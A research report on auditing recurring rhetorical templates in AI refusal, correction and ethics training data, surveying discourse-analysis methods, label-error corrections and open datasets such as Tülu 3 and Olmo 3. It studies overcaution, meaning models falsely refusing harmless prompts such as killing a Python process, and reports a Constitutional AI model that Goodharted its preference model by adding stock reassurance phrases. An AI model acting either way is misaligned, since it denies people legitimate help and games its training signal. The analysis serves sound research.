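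In Yelp reviews, people used more temporal and evaluative relations, while machines used more background relations. The structure of human writing also varied more across kinds of text. In refusals, a motif could capture several reasons that jointly support one decision.

The weakness of this method is that rewording a text can change its parse tree. In *End-to-End Argument Mining over Varying Rhetorical Structures* (2024), automatic parsers gave paraphrases of the same short arguments exactly the same structure in only 4% of English pairs. Rewording should change small motifs less than whole trees, but an auditor would have to check this on refusals. A motif count also ignores position, so an opening concession counts the same as one near the end.

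#### Questions answered

*QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares texts by the questions they implicitly answer. GPT-4o divides each text into segments, removes names and other details, and writes one or two questions for each segment. The refusals about the door and the sick note both answer "What harm could this cause?", though one mentions a frightened neighbour and the other a misled employer.

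For each question *q* from a segment *S<sub>i</sub>* of one text, GPT-4o finds the set *A<sub>q</sub>* of sentences in the other text that answer it. The similarity of *S<sub>i</sub>* to a segment *T<sub>j</sub>* of the other text is the average share of those sentences that lie in *T<sub>j</sub>*:

$$\mathrm{sim}(S_i \to T_j) = \frac{1}{|Q_i|} \sum_{q \in Q_i} \frac{|A_q \cap T_j|}{|A_q|},$$

where *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the set of questions from *S<sub>i</sub>*. The method repeats the calculation in the opposite direction and takes the harmonic mean, which is high only when both values are high. A template is a run of consecutive segments that match.

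QUDsim agreed with human judgments about matching segments more than the alternatives did, but its agreement was still low, with an F1 of 0.38. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.36 when asked directly for a similarity score, and comparing shared words scored 0.30. The task is also hard for people, since the segments that two annotators chose overlapped by 0.56 on average. Only 10 of the 100 documents had human authors.

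Segments of model-written text averaged about five sentences, so a typical refusal would form only one or two segments, too few to contain a run. An auditor would need to divide refusals into shorter segments. The method also cannot distinguish a good reason from an empty one, because a reason specific to counterfeiting and one that fits any crime answer the same question.

#### Evenness of rhetorical devices

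Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, measures how evenly devices such as rhetorical questions and groups of three are spread over a text. The method divides the text into *K* windows of up to 50 words, finds the share *p<sub>k</sub>* of all devices that falls in each window, and calculates the normalized entropy

$$\eta = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

The value is 1 if every window has the same number of devices and approaches 0 if they cluster in one place. Argumentative essays by models averaged 0.753, and those by human experts averaged 0.666. Bakhshi interprets this to mean that experts save their devices for the points in the argument where they are needed. A language model labeled the devices, and Bakhshi did not check its labels against those of human coders.

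This measure might suit long ethical answers. It is undefined for a refusal of 50 words or fewer, because there is only one window and log<sub>2</sub> 1 is zero. It also ignores which devices occur and in what order, so a text with one rhetorical question in every window scores the same as a text with a different device in each.

For short refusals, sequences and transitions of discourse relations are probably the best starting point. QUDsim could help with longer answers that share a plan but few connectives.

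### Choosing a fair comparison

A template rate means little without a rate for comparable human text. Shaib and colleagues found six-tag templates in an average of 95% of model-written movie summaries, but only 38% of human-written ones. For summaries of medical evidence, the averages were 88.3% for models and 83.3% for humans, because people also write those to a formula. Refusals may be more like the medical summaries in this respect.

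An audit needs human refusals of the same requests, written by people who aren't following the dataset's guidelines. If these refusals use the template as often as the dataset does, the dataset's writers added little to how people ordinarily refuse. The audit also needs non-safety answers from the dataset's source on matched topics, such as how door locks work or what a sick note must contain. These show whether the template appears in all of the source's answers or only in its refusals.

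Model answers can't replace human ones, even when the prompt asks for variety. In *Argument Collapse*, models told to diversify their essays still devoted 89.7% of paragraphs to argumentation, compared with 71.5% for people. Instructions can also create differences between model and human essays. Bakhshi's prompt told the models to take a clear position and acknowledge a counterargument, while the human essays came from magazines and websites, so the prompt may explain some of the contrast.

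The fair comparison for a trained model's answers is with the same model's answers before safety training. Shaib and colleagues followed OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, through its saved checkpoints. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. By the first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity was about 200 for text that matched the templates and 500 for other text. They also searched a sample of OLMo's pretraining data and found 75% of the templates that the model produced, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. Much of what looks like the influence of fine-tuning may therefore come from pretraining. However, the result concerns short grammatical patterns, and a full refusal with an acknowledgement and an alternative is presumably much rarer on the web.

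Length needs separate treatment. A long answer has room for more relations, so any difference in length between refusals and other answers will produce a difference in template rate. Logistic regression is the usual remedy:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{refuse})}{1 - P(\text{refuse})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 \log \ell + \gamma_{\text{topic}},$$

where *t* is 1 if the answer contains the template and 0 if not, ℓ is its length and γ is an adjustment for its topic. The quantity *e*<sup>β₁</sup> then compares the odds of refusal with and without the template, for answers of equal length on the same topic. This can remove too much, because acknowledging a worry and offering an alternative is part of what makes an answer longer. Auditors should report the result with and without the adjustment.

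### Correcting for labelling errors

All these comparisons depend on a program that makes mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a labeller detects concession in 62% of refusals and 18% of other answers. The odds of a concession are the share of answers with one divided by the share without, so the odds ratio between the two groups is

$$\frac{0.62/0.38}{0.18/0.82} \approx 7.4.$$

Checking by hand shows that the labeller flags 70% of the answers that contain a concession. This is its sensitivity, *s*. It also flags 5% of the answers that contain none, its false positive rate, *f*. If the true share is θ, the labeller will report

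$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes a labeller better than random guessing, with *s* greater than *f*. In the example, the corrected share is (0.62 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 88%, for refusals and (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 20%, for other answers. The odds ratio rises from about 7 to about 28 because the labeller's mistakes had made the groups look more alike than they were.

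The corrected odds ratio of 28 is less precise than it looks. If the sensitivity of 70% came from 100 answers with a true concession, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 79%. At a sensitivity of 79%, the corrected share for refusals is 77% and the odds ratio is about 16. At 61%, the corrected share is above 100%, which is impossible, so the odds ratio is meaningless. An auditor could say with some confidence that the association is strong, but not that the odds ratio is 28.

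*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the result. Its researchers estimated how often pairs of reviews of the same paper made similar points. They resampled their 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, and each time also drew new values for the labeller's sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases it labels correctly, or 1 − *f*). They resampled whole papers because reviews of the same paper are related. An audit should likewise resample whole batches of answers that share a writer or a generating prompt.

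#### Errors per relation and per answer

The error rates and the observed share have to refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on customer-transaction agents, reports a mismatch of this kind in its own analysis and presents its corrected figures only as rough illustrations.

Suppose a labeller wrongly labels 5% of individual relations as concessions, and these errors are independent of each other. An answer with eight relations and no concession then has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>) of at least one false alarm. The 5% in the invented example must therefore be a rate per answer, which the auditor has to measure by checking whole answers.

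*Catching One in Five* also warns that a near-zero rate from an insensitive check gives almost no information about the true rate. A labeller that found no corrective contrast in a dataset might be unable to recognize it.

#### When the error rates differ between groups

The correction assumed that one pair of error rates applies to both refusals and other answers, which is doubtful. Refusals may signal most of their concessions with "but", which is easy to detect, while other answers leave more of them implicit. *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?* (2023) reviews evidence that how often relations occur and how writers signal them vary between kinds of text. Longer answers are also more likely to produce a false alarm. On the arithmetic above, the chance is 19% for a refusal with four relations and 46% for an answer with twelve.

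The table keeps the observed shares of 62% and 18% and changes only the invented error rates.

| Error rates | Concession in refusals | Concession in other answers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62% | 18% | 7.4 |
| Sensitivity 70% and false positives 5% in both groups | 88% | 20% | 28.5 |
| Sensitivity 90% in refusals and 50% in others; false positives 5% in both | 67% | 29% | 5.0 |
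| Sensitivity 95% and false positives 55% in refusals; 70% and 5% in others | 17.5% | 20% | 0.8 |

In the third row, the labeller is better at finding concessions in refusals than in the other group. A checking sample with equal numbers of true concessions from each group would give an average sensitivity of 70%. An auditor who used that average to correct both groups would report an odds ratio of 28.5 when the true value was 5.0, and the uncorrected odds ratio would have been closer. The reversal in the last row could happen if the labeller counted every "I'm sorry, but I can't" as a concession and the auditor's guidelines did not.

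Such reversals also occur with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to grade two other models' answers to test questions with known solutions. On biology questions, applying a grader's error rates for one model to both produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. One grader was much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's, with *s* − *f* of 0.09 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

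This difference, *s* − *f*, is Youden's *J*. The correction multiplies any mismatch in error rates between groups by 1/*J*, and the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/*J*², so a poor labeller distorts the results more than you would expect from its raw accuracy. In Fiedler's simulations, when *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

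Fiedler advises reporting *J* for each group, and the difference between groups, with confidence intervals. For a template audit, this means hand-labelling separate samples of refusals and other answers, which roughly doubles the work. With those samples, a different estimator, PPI++, may be a better choice because it remained reliable across Fiedler's simulations. PPI++ takes the share of concessions in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the program's rate in the full data and its rate in that sample.

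### Predicting the label from form alone

A form-only baseline tests all the templates together, whereas an odds ratio describes one at a time. The auditor keeps only the sequence of relation labels from each answer and trains a simple classifier to predict whether the answer refuses or complies. If half the answers are refusals, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the invented example, guessing "refusal" whenever the labeller reports a concession would give 72%, the average of 62% and 82%. A classifier that uses the whole sequence would probably do better.

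The idea comes from research on natural language inference, in which a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine the answer, but the classifier got 67.0% right on SNLI, the main dataset of the time, where always choosing the most common label would have got 34.3% right.

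The clues came from how people had written the data. Workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis of each kind. They often made a false hypothesis by adding a negation and an open one by adding a purpose. The guidelines included the example "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may have given workers the idea of adding a purpose. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were open. An auditor should therefore train a second classifier on length alone to see how much the relations add beyond length.

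*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended including it whenever a new dataset is described. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), the baseline did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. Machine-written data have the same problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares similar patterns. An auditor could likewise train the form-only classifier on one safety dataset and test it on another to see whether the two share patterns.

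The comparison with inference data is limited because an inference model reads the hypothesis as input, while an assistant has to write its answer, so it can't use the form of a finished refusal to decide whether to refuse. The comparison fits reward models and other graders best, because they read finished answers and could score them by their form. The better test for graders is to predict from form alone which answer in a preference pair the raters chose. For an assistant, a strong form-only result means that once an answer has begun in the usual way, its remaining moves can be predicted without the facts of the request.

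The auditor should also remove the refusal statement before labelling. Otherwise the classifier may score well only because declining produces a distinctive relation, which is expected and harmless.

#### An available shortcut and a learned one

A high score shows that form carries information about the label, but not that a model trained on the full data uses that information. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the baseline is a different model. It relies on form because it has no other input.

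Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the distinction using examples that a classifier could solve without the context. They edited the context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the premise had a girl walking an ox through a green field, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" false. In the edited premise she rides it through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer both times.

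A model trained on the original, flawed data usually changed its answer correctly on 600 such examples. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% for the eighth, which turned an open hypothesis into a true one. A classifier given only the words and short phrases of both texts scored 16% and 24% on the two halves of the set. The model had learned to use the context despite the shortcut, though not in every case.

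For safety data, the equivalent edit would change the neighbour's door to the user's own. If a model still refused and gave the usual reasons, that would directly show the failure that the form-only baseline can only suggest.

A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of templates either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some simple patterns appear only when both parts of the input are visible. Its examples include several hypotheses about a crying boy that are false when the premise mentions a camera and true when it doesn't. Likewise, an opening concession might predict refusal only for requests that begin "Can you help me". The auditor could look for such combinations by giving the classifier a few surface features of the request along with the relation sequence.

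### Retraining and looking inside the model

To test whether a shortcut matters, the auditor has to change the form of the refusals and see how the model's behavior changes. A useful experiment would need four versions of the same refusals, combining either fixed or varied structure with reasons that are either specific to the request or generic. The requests, decisions and average length would stay the same. If varying the structure reduces false refusals while the reasons remain specific, the fixed structure was part of the problem. If only the specificity of the reasons makes a difference, the template was probably harmless.

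Whoever rewrites the answers will introduce habits of their own, so the same writer or model should rewrite all four versions, including those that keep the template. The form-only baseline should be used to check that the varied version is less predictable, and annotators who don't know the purpose of the experiment should check that the reasons still match. Results from a single training run can be due to chance, so each version needs several runs.

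It may also become possible to examine how a model processes these relations internally. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) gave GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, the start of a sentence and two possible endings. The right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". The prompts differ only in the connective, so any difference in the model's internal activity must come from it.

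They then used activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing some of its internal values with those from the other. For a connection *e* between two parts of the model, the effect is

$$g(e) = L(x_{\text{but}} \mid e \leftarrow e_{\text{so}}) - L(x_{\text{but}}),$$

where *L* is the model's score for the canteen visit minus its score for the closed canteen. A large effect means that the connection helps carry the meaning of the connective. Testing each connection separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects with a much faster approximation. For most relations, about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, were enough to restore some 90% of the full model's preference. The same number of random connections restored almost none of it.

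The 13 relations they studied include concession, contrast, equivalence and substitution. An auditor could look for the concession circuit in a model before and after safety training, and test whether altering the circuit changes the decision to refuse or only the wording. If the decision changes, that would be evidence that the model's judgment depends on rhetorical form.

That experiment is not yet practical. Miao and Kan's model chose between two given endings, and its accuracy was only about 80% after training for the task. To refuse, a model must decide what to answer and write it. The circuits for any two relations also shared 80 to 120 of their 200 connections, so altering the circuit for concession would probably disturb the others. A change in the model's refusals would then be hard to attribute to concession.

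## What patterns have been found in refusal, correction and ethics datasets?

No published audit appears to apply discourse-relation labels to refusal, correction or ethics training data. Researchers have counted the topics in such data and the reasons for refusing, but have rarely studied the form of the answers. The evidence on form is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns who wrote the answers and what instructions they followed.

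### Refusals in general chat data

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, classified 8,650 refusals from public training data by the reason for refusing. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and most of the others came from general instruction datasets such as OpenOrca. Chatbots wrote most of these refusals, and none of the listed sources is a purpose-built safety dataset.

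The researchers began with a small set of known refusals, then searched for answers with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). A language model checked the candidates, and the researchers repeated the search with the enlarged set. This method collects refusals efficiently but favours those that resemble the first ones, so the collection is a poor basis for estimating how uniform refusals are.

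The 16 categories come from earlier taxonomies and from reading the collected refusals. Some cover things a model should not do, such as breaking the law, invading someone's privacy or producing explicit content. Others cover things it cannot do, for example because it lacks a skill, can't produce images or doesn't have the file the user asks about. The categories overlap. For example, a text-only model has two reasons to refuse a request for an explicit picture.

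The researchers also considered a category for ethical considerations, because many refusals appealed to ethics. They dropped it because these appeals mostly accompanied another reason. The labels are less useful for a template audit without this category, since an appeal to ethics that accompanies many different reasons could well be a recurring template.

#### Agreement between annotators

For the full collection, GPT-4o proposed labels and one of eight annotators checked them. Four annotators then labelled 501 of the refusals independently, without seeing the proposals. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

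$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between pairs of annotators it ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. All four chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals, but for 10.2% they chose at least four different categories between them.

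The researchers had picked these 501 refusals for variety, which favoured unusual cases, so agreement on ordinary refusals is probably higher. They also attribute the disagreement to the wording of the refusals. Many included no reason, or only a vague one, so the annotators had to guess it from the request. In this report's terms, these answers have a refusal statement but little or no rationale.

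#### What the classifiers can do

The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic refusals, 8,000 for each of 13 categories. The best one agreed with the annotators' most common label for 52.5% of the 501 refusals, and with at least one annotator for 78.1%. Mistral Large was the best of nine general-purpose models, at 52.1%. All nine date from 2024 or earlier, so a current model would probably do better. The classifier's advantage was its cost, about half a cent per thousand refusals compared with about $10 for GPT-4o.

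At that accuracy, the classifier can sort a large dataset only roughly. It also sorts refusals by reason, so "I'm sorry, but I can't help, because that is illegal" and "That would be illegal" belong in the same category. An auditor could still use the categories to check whether a template appears in refusals for several reasons or for only one.

The synthetic refusals are less useful for studying form. The researchers had a language model rewrite each refusal in five ways, including a "soft" version that declines gently and offers an alternative, and a more empathetic version. Combined with 14 kinds of change to the requests, these rewrites produced about 7.2 million examples. Frequent acknowledgements and alternatives in that set would mostly reflect the rewriting instructions.

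Kim and Kim found that most refusals in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset consist of a refusal statement followed by a rationale, which is the closest thing to a count of rhetorical forms in purpose-built data.

### Safety data in open training mixtures

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The reports *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) list the same three sources of safety prompts:

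- CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some are unsafe, but others are incomplete, impossible to answer or addressed to the model as if it were human.
- WildJailbreak contains direct requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.
- WildGuardMix also covers direct and adversarial prompts, and its creators built it to train a moderation tool.

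The table shows the combined total of the three sources for each stage of training. Olmo 3 Think, unlike Olmo 3 Instruct, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Training data | Safety prompts | Share of all prompts | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, SFT | 110,983 | 11.8% | People or leading models; GPT-4o replaced answers by weaker models |
| *Olmo 3* Think 7B, SFT | 89,642 | 4.0% | DeepSeek R1, with its reasoning |
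| *Olmo 3* Think, DPO | 11,881 | 5.9% | Qwen 3 32B (chosen) and Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected) |
| *Olmo 3* Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 5.1% | Several models; GPT-4.1 replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| *Olmo 3* Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 10.3% | The same two Qwen models, plus other models whose answers a GPT model ranked |

These are counts of prompts, not refusals. The sources include harmless requests, some of which resemble harmful ones, that the model should help with. The Tülu 3 developers found that contrasting prompts of this kind, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent false refusals. When they removed all the safety data from the 8-billion-parameter model's SFT mix, its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed roughly the same.

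A dataset's name also doesn't reliably show who wrote its answers. *WildGuard* (2024) describes 86,759 training items in WildGuardMix, of which 48,783 are prompts with no answer. The Tülu 3 developers thought weaker models had written the existing answers and had GPT-4o write new ones. A template found in Tülu 3's "WildGuardMix refusals" would therefore reflect how GPT-4o writes.

Olmo 3's developers often paired a large model's answer with a much smaller model's to create a clear difference in quality in the preference data. If the large model acknowledges the user's feelings more often than the small one when it refuses, DPO can reinforce the acknowledgement along with whatever makes the answer better. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of these pairs. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and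 multi-turn data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which may also have reduced any reward for a longer template.

#### Refusals that developers standardize or remove

Some developers choose a fixed form on purpose. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) used one of 20 set sentences, such as "I can't assist with that" and "I must decline that request", as the answer to every harmful request in its experiments, to keep the model from overfitting to one pattern. But the sentences differ almost entirely in wording. They all have the same structure, a refusal with no rationale, so a relation-based audit would find a single template.

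*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes another source of uniformity. For each prompt in its safety data, a model wrote several ordinary answers and one refusal that a system instruction forced. The refusals were sampled at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token, so they probably vary less than refusals sampled at a higher temperature.

Developers also delete refusals. Before adding its own safety data, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) removed answers containing phrases such as "I apologize, but" from a general instruction mix, to keep the model from learning contradictory ways of refusing. *How I Aligned Your Model* started with Olmo 3's instruction data and dropped everything derived from WildGuardMix, as well as every reply that opened with a refusal. After such filtering, most of the remaining refusals come from the new safety data, and the model sees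 fewer other ways to decline. Auditors would miss this if they examined only the original datasets, so they should examine the final mix.

The form of safety data is also changing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking with "safe completions", which aim for the most helpful answer that is still safe. Such an answer may help with part of a request and decline the rest. Templates found in older refusal data may therefore be rarer in newer models' data, though most proprietary models' training data are not public.

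### Moral language in chatbots' refusals

*‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) examines the rhetoric chatbots use when refusing unsafe requests. It uses appraisal analysis, a method from systemic functional linguistics for describing how speakers evaluate things and position themselves towards others. In this method, judgments of propriety are about whether conduct is right or wrong.

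The refusals open with an apology, then tend to judge whether the request is proper and advise the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate". An apology usually lowers the speaker's standing a little, while moral advice puts the speaker in a position to instruct. This combination is a plausible template, but an analysis of discourse relations alone would capture only part of it. For example, "I'm sorry, but I don't have that file" and "I'm sorry, but that would be wrong" both contain a concession, but only the second evaluates the user's conduct.

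Zappavigna studied what chatbots write, not their training data. The pattern could come from supervised examples, preference training or the way people moralize in pretraining text.

### Corrections

Correction data can mean either answers that correct a user's false claim or answers that a model has revised after criticism. The second kind, critique-and-revision data, is better documented.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that when they collected their earlier data, they asked crowd workers to choose the less harmful of two answers, and the workers rewarded evasive ones. The resulting models often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that", a clear case of rating instructions shaping the form of refusals. The constitutional method was meant to produce a model that explains its objections.

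The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response, and often gives one. It then gets one instruction to identify what is wrong with its answer and another to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the paper's example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model first recommends an app. In its critique, the model mentions privacy and the law. In its revision, it calls hacking the wifi "an invasion of their privacy", advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

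The researchers used 182,831 such prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. A single model then wrote four revisions for each prompt, about 730,000 in total, under instructions drawn at random from 16 principles, many of which were similar. The researchers expected that using more principles would make the revisions more diverse, but they did not measure this.

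The final training examples contain the prompt and a revision, but not the first answer or the critique. They therefore never show one answer being rejected in favour of another, and they largely lose the "not this, but that" structure of a correction. They look like refusal data with reasons. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the first answers, so a revision can have the right tone even when the critique behind it is poor. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores.

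#### Boilerplate after too much training

*Constitutional AI* also contains an early report of a moral template that emerged during training. After the supervised stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers trained a preference model (a type of reward model) on its choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to score well on the preference model. When overtrained this way, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its answers to most of the adversarial prompts.

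In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The reply rejects the idea, says it understands why the user might wonder, restates the rejection after "But", tells the user that they are valued and offers to listen. The rejection is correct and relevant, but the user never expressed a need for reassurance or for someone to listen, and both would fit almost any sensitive question.

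Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, where a model raises its score on a measure in ways that no longer serve the measure's purpose. They reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers and by making the preference labels less extreme. For example, when the comparing model reasoned step by step, they limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%. They judged these remedies by reading samples and did not report how often the phrases appeared before or after the changes.

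This observation is about a 52-billion-parameter model from 2022, so it can't be used to estimate how common such boilerplate is today. Auditing only the supervised examples may not be enough, since the researchers observed the phrases after training the assistant against the preference model.

#### False premises

Answers that correct a user's false claim are harder to isolate in the open mixtures. FalseQA, a dataset of questions with false premises, is one of several sources in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The Tülu 3 developers used 41,635 UltraFeedback prompts for preference tuning and none for SFT, but they don't report how many came from FalseQA. The preference data for Olmo 3 also include UltraFeedback. Auditors will need to separate the false-premise questions from the rest before they can count "not X, but Y" in corrections.

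von Recum and colleagues' "Invalid Premise" category covers a related case, in which a model declines because the request is contradictory or makes no sense. Annotators often gave such refusals other labels as well. These answers point out a problem with the question, but they need not supply the correct fact, so they are only a partial substitute for correction data.

### Ethics data

The format of an ethics dataset limits what a model can copy from it. In ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, a model reads a short scenario or statement and predicts a moral judgment about it. Crowd workers wrote most of the scenarios. The data contain no written advice, so a model trained on the labels gets no examples of how to argue for a verdict.

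The scenarios can still follow a pattern. Some statements about fairness have the form "I usually do this for someone, but I didn't today, because…", and the model must decide whether the reason is acceptable. An invented pair might end "because she was away" and "because she had a new coat". Both statements have the same form, and the correct label depends only on the content of the reason. This is a good way to test moral judgment separately from form, although other clues in the wording could predict the label.

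ProsocialDialog (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of conversations in which GPT-3 wrote the problematic remarks and crowd workers wrote replies that steer the speaker towards better behavior. The workers based their replies on rules of thumb, short moral statements such as "It's wrong to read someone's messages without permission" (an invented example).

Because the replies are free text, they can follow a template. They all serve a similar purpose, so one would expect many to acknowledge the remark, object to it and ask a question or suggest something else. No one has counted how often they do so. But the rules of thumb record the moral point that each reply was supposed to make, and ordinary refusal data lack such a record. If replies based on very different rules have the same sequence of relations, an auditor can be more confident that the sequence is a template and not a consequence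 of the moral content.

### Which datasets would permit a discourse audit?

The closest published method is in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a framework for auditing preference data. It labels dialogue acts, such as validating a user's feelings, and measures how early the first validation occurs:

$$\mathrm{VO} = \frac{\text{token position of the first validation}}{\text{number of tokens in the answer}}.$$

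The value is near 0 when an answer opens with validation and 1 when it contains none. An auditor could apply this measure directly to refusals that begin "I understand that…".

The framework also divides refusals into two styles. Formulaic refusals contain stock safety phrases, which a keyword search detects. Supportive refusals acknowledge the user's emotions and refer them to other help. But supportive refusals can also follow a strong template, as when every refusal in a dataset acknowledges a feeling, declines and gives a helpline number. The framework would still count these as supportive, so sorting refusals by style can't replace an analysis of recurring sequences.

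Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are the best open data for a first audit of refusals. Olmo 3 Think reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts with new answers written by DeepSeek R1. An auditor can match the prompts and compare R1's refusals with those in Tülu 3, many of which GPT-4o wrote. If both models use the same sequence for a request, it may come from the task of refusing or from the models' shared tendencies, while a sequence that only one uses is more likely to be specific to that model. The comparison should cover only the final answers, because R1's responses also include reasoning.

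That reasoning deserves a separate audit because it is where a model would weigh harms before deciding. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) offers a scheme for labelling such text as a graph, in which distant steps can support or attack each other, or mark a return to an earlier point. An RST tree can't represent many of these links. The scheme was designed for reasoning in general, so an auditor would have to test it on safety data first.

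The main thing missing is a set of human-written refusals for a fair comparison. Tülu 3's SFT mix includes two general datasets written by people, No Robots (9,500 prompts) and OpenAssistant (7,132 prompts). They may contain enough refusals for a rough comparison, but they cover different requests from the safety data.

For moral advice, ProsocialDialog is a better starting point than ETHICS because it contains written replies. The critique-and-revision data from *Constitutional AI* would suit an audit of corrections, but the researchers released only principles, prompts and sample answers. Auditors could generate a new set with the same method and keep the first answers and critiques to check whether each revision fixes the fault identified in the critique or only sounds more moral.

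## What does a fixed refusal sentence teach a model?

Kim and Kim carried out a version of the audit's last step, retraining. They rewrote the same refusals in several forms, trained models on each form, and compared which requests the models refused. They suspected that the refusal statement, a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", causes false refusals. If nearly every answer to a harmful request opens with that sentence, a model can learn to write it whenever a prompt contains a word such as "kill" or "shoot", even when the user wants to kill a frozen program or shoot a photo.

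### One set of refusals in several forms

Kim and Kim took the requests from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, where they found that 1,922 of the 2,163 answers open with a known refusal phrase followed by an explanation. They sampled 256 examples and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each answer as one refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale.

The same model then produced the other versions. Some kept only the statement or only the rationale, and some moved the statement to the middle or the end. Two versions had a rationale but no statement. One rationale was request-specific, naming the action, and the other was generic, as in the two rationales about counterfeiting money quoted at the start.

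Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5) on each version. They added 1,024 general examples from Alpaca to every training set, so refusals made up a fifth of the data.

### How to count a false refusal

To measure false refusals, a researcher needs prompts that look harmful but aren't. XSTest has 250 such prompts written by people, including "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Kim and Kim used the safe prompts and a similar set called OKTest. They used AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct to check that the models still refused harmful requests. Two later benchmarks are OR-Bench, which has 80,000 written prompts, and *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses spoken ones. The Qwen3-Omni model refused 48.8% of the harmless queries in *AOR-Bench*.

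False-refusal rates depend heavily on the benchmark. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of harmless prompts on XSTest but 11.1% on OR-Bench. There was almost no correlation (*r* = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused less than 1% of harmless prompts and complied with less than 1% of harmful ones, so a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

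The rates also depend on who or what judges the answers, and by what rule. Kim and Kim used Llama 3.3 as the judge. On harmless prompts, it counted any answer with an apology, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if help followed. In one of their examples, a user asks how to shoot a goal in football, and the answer counts as a refusal because the model apologizes for having no physical abilities before listing tips on technique. A more lenient rule raised one model's measured compliance on XSTest from 71% to 81%, while human graders put it at 74%.

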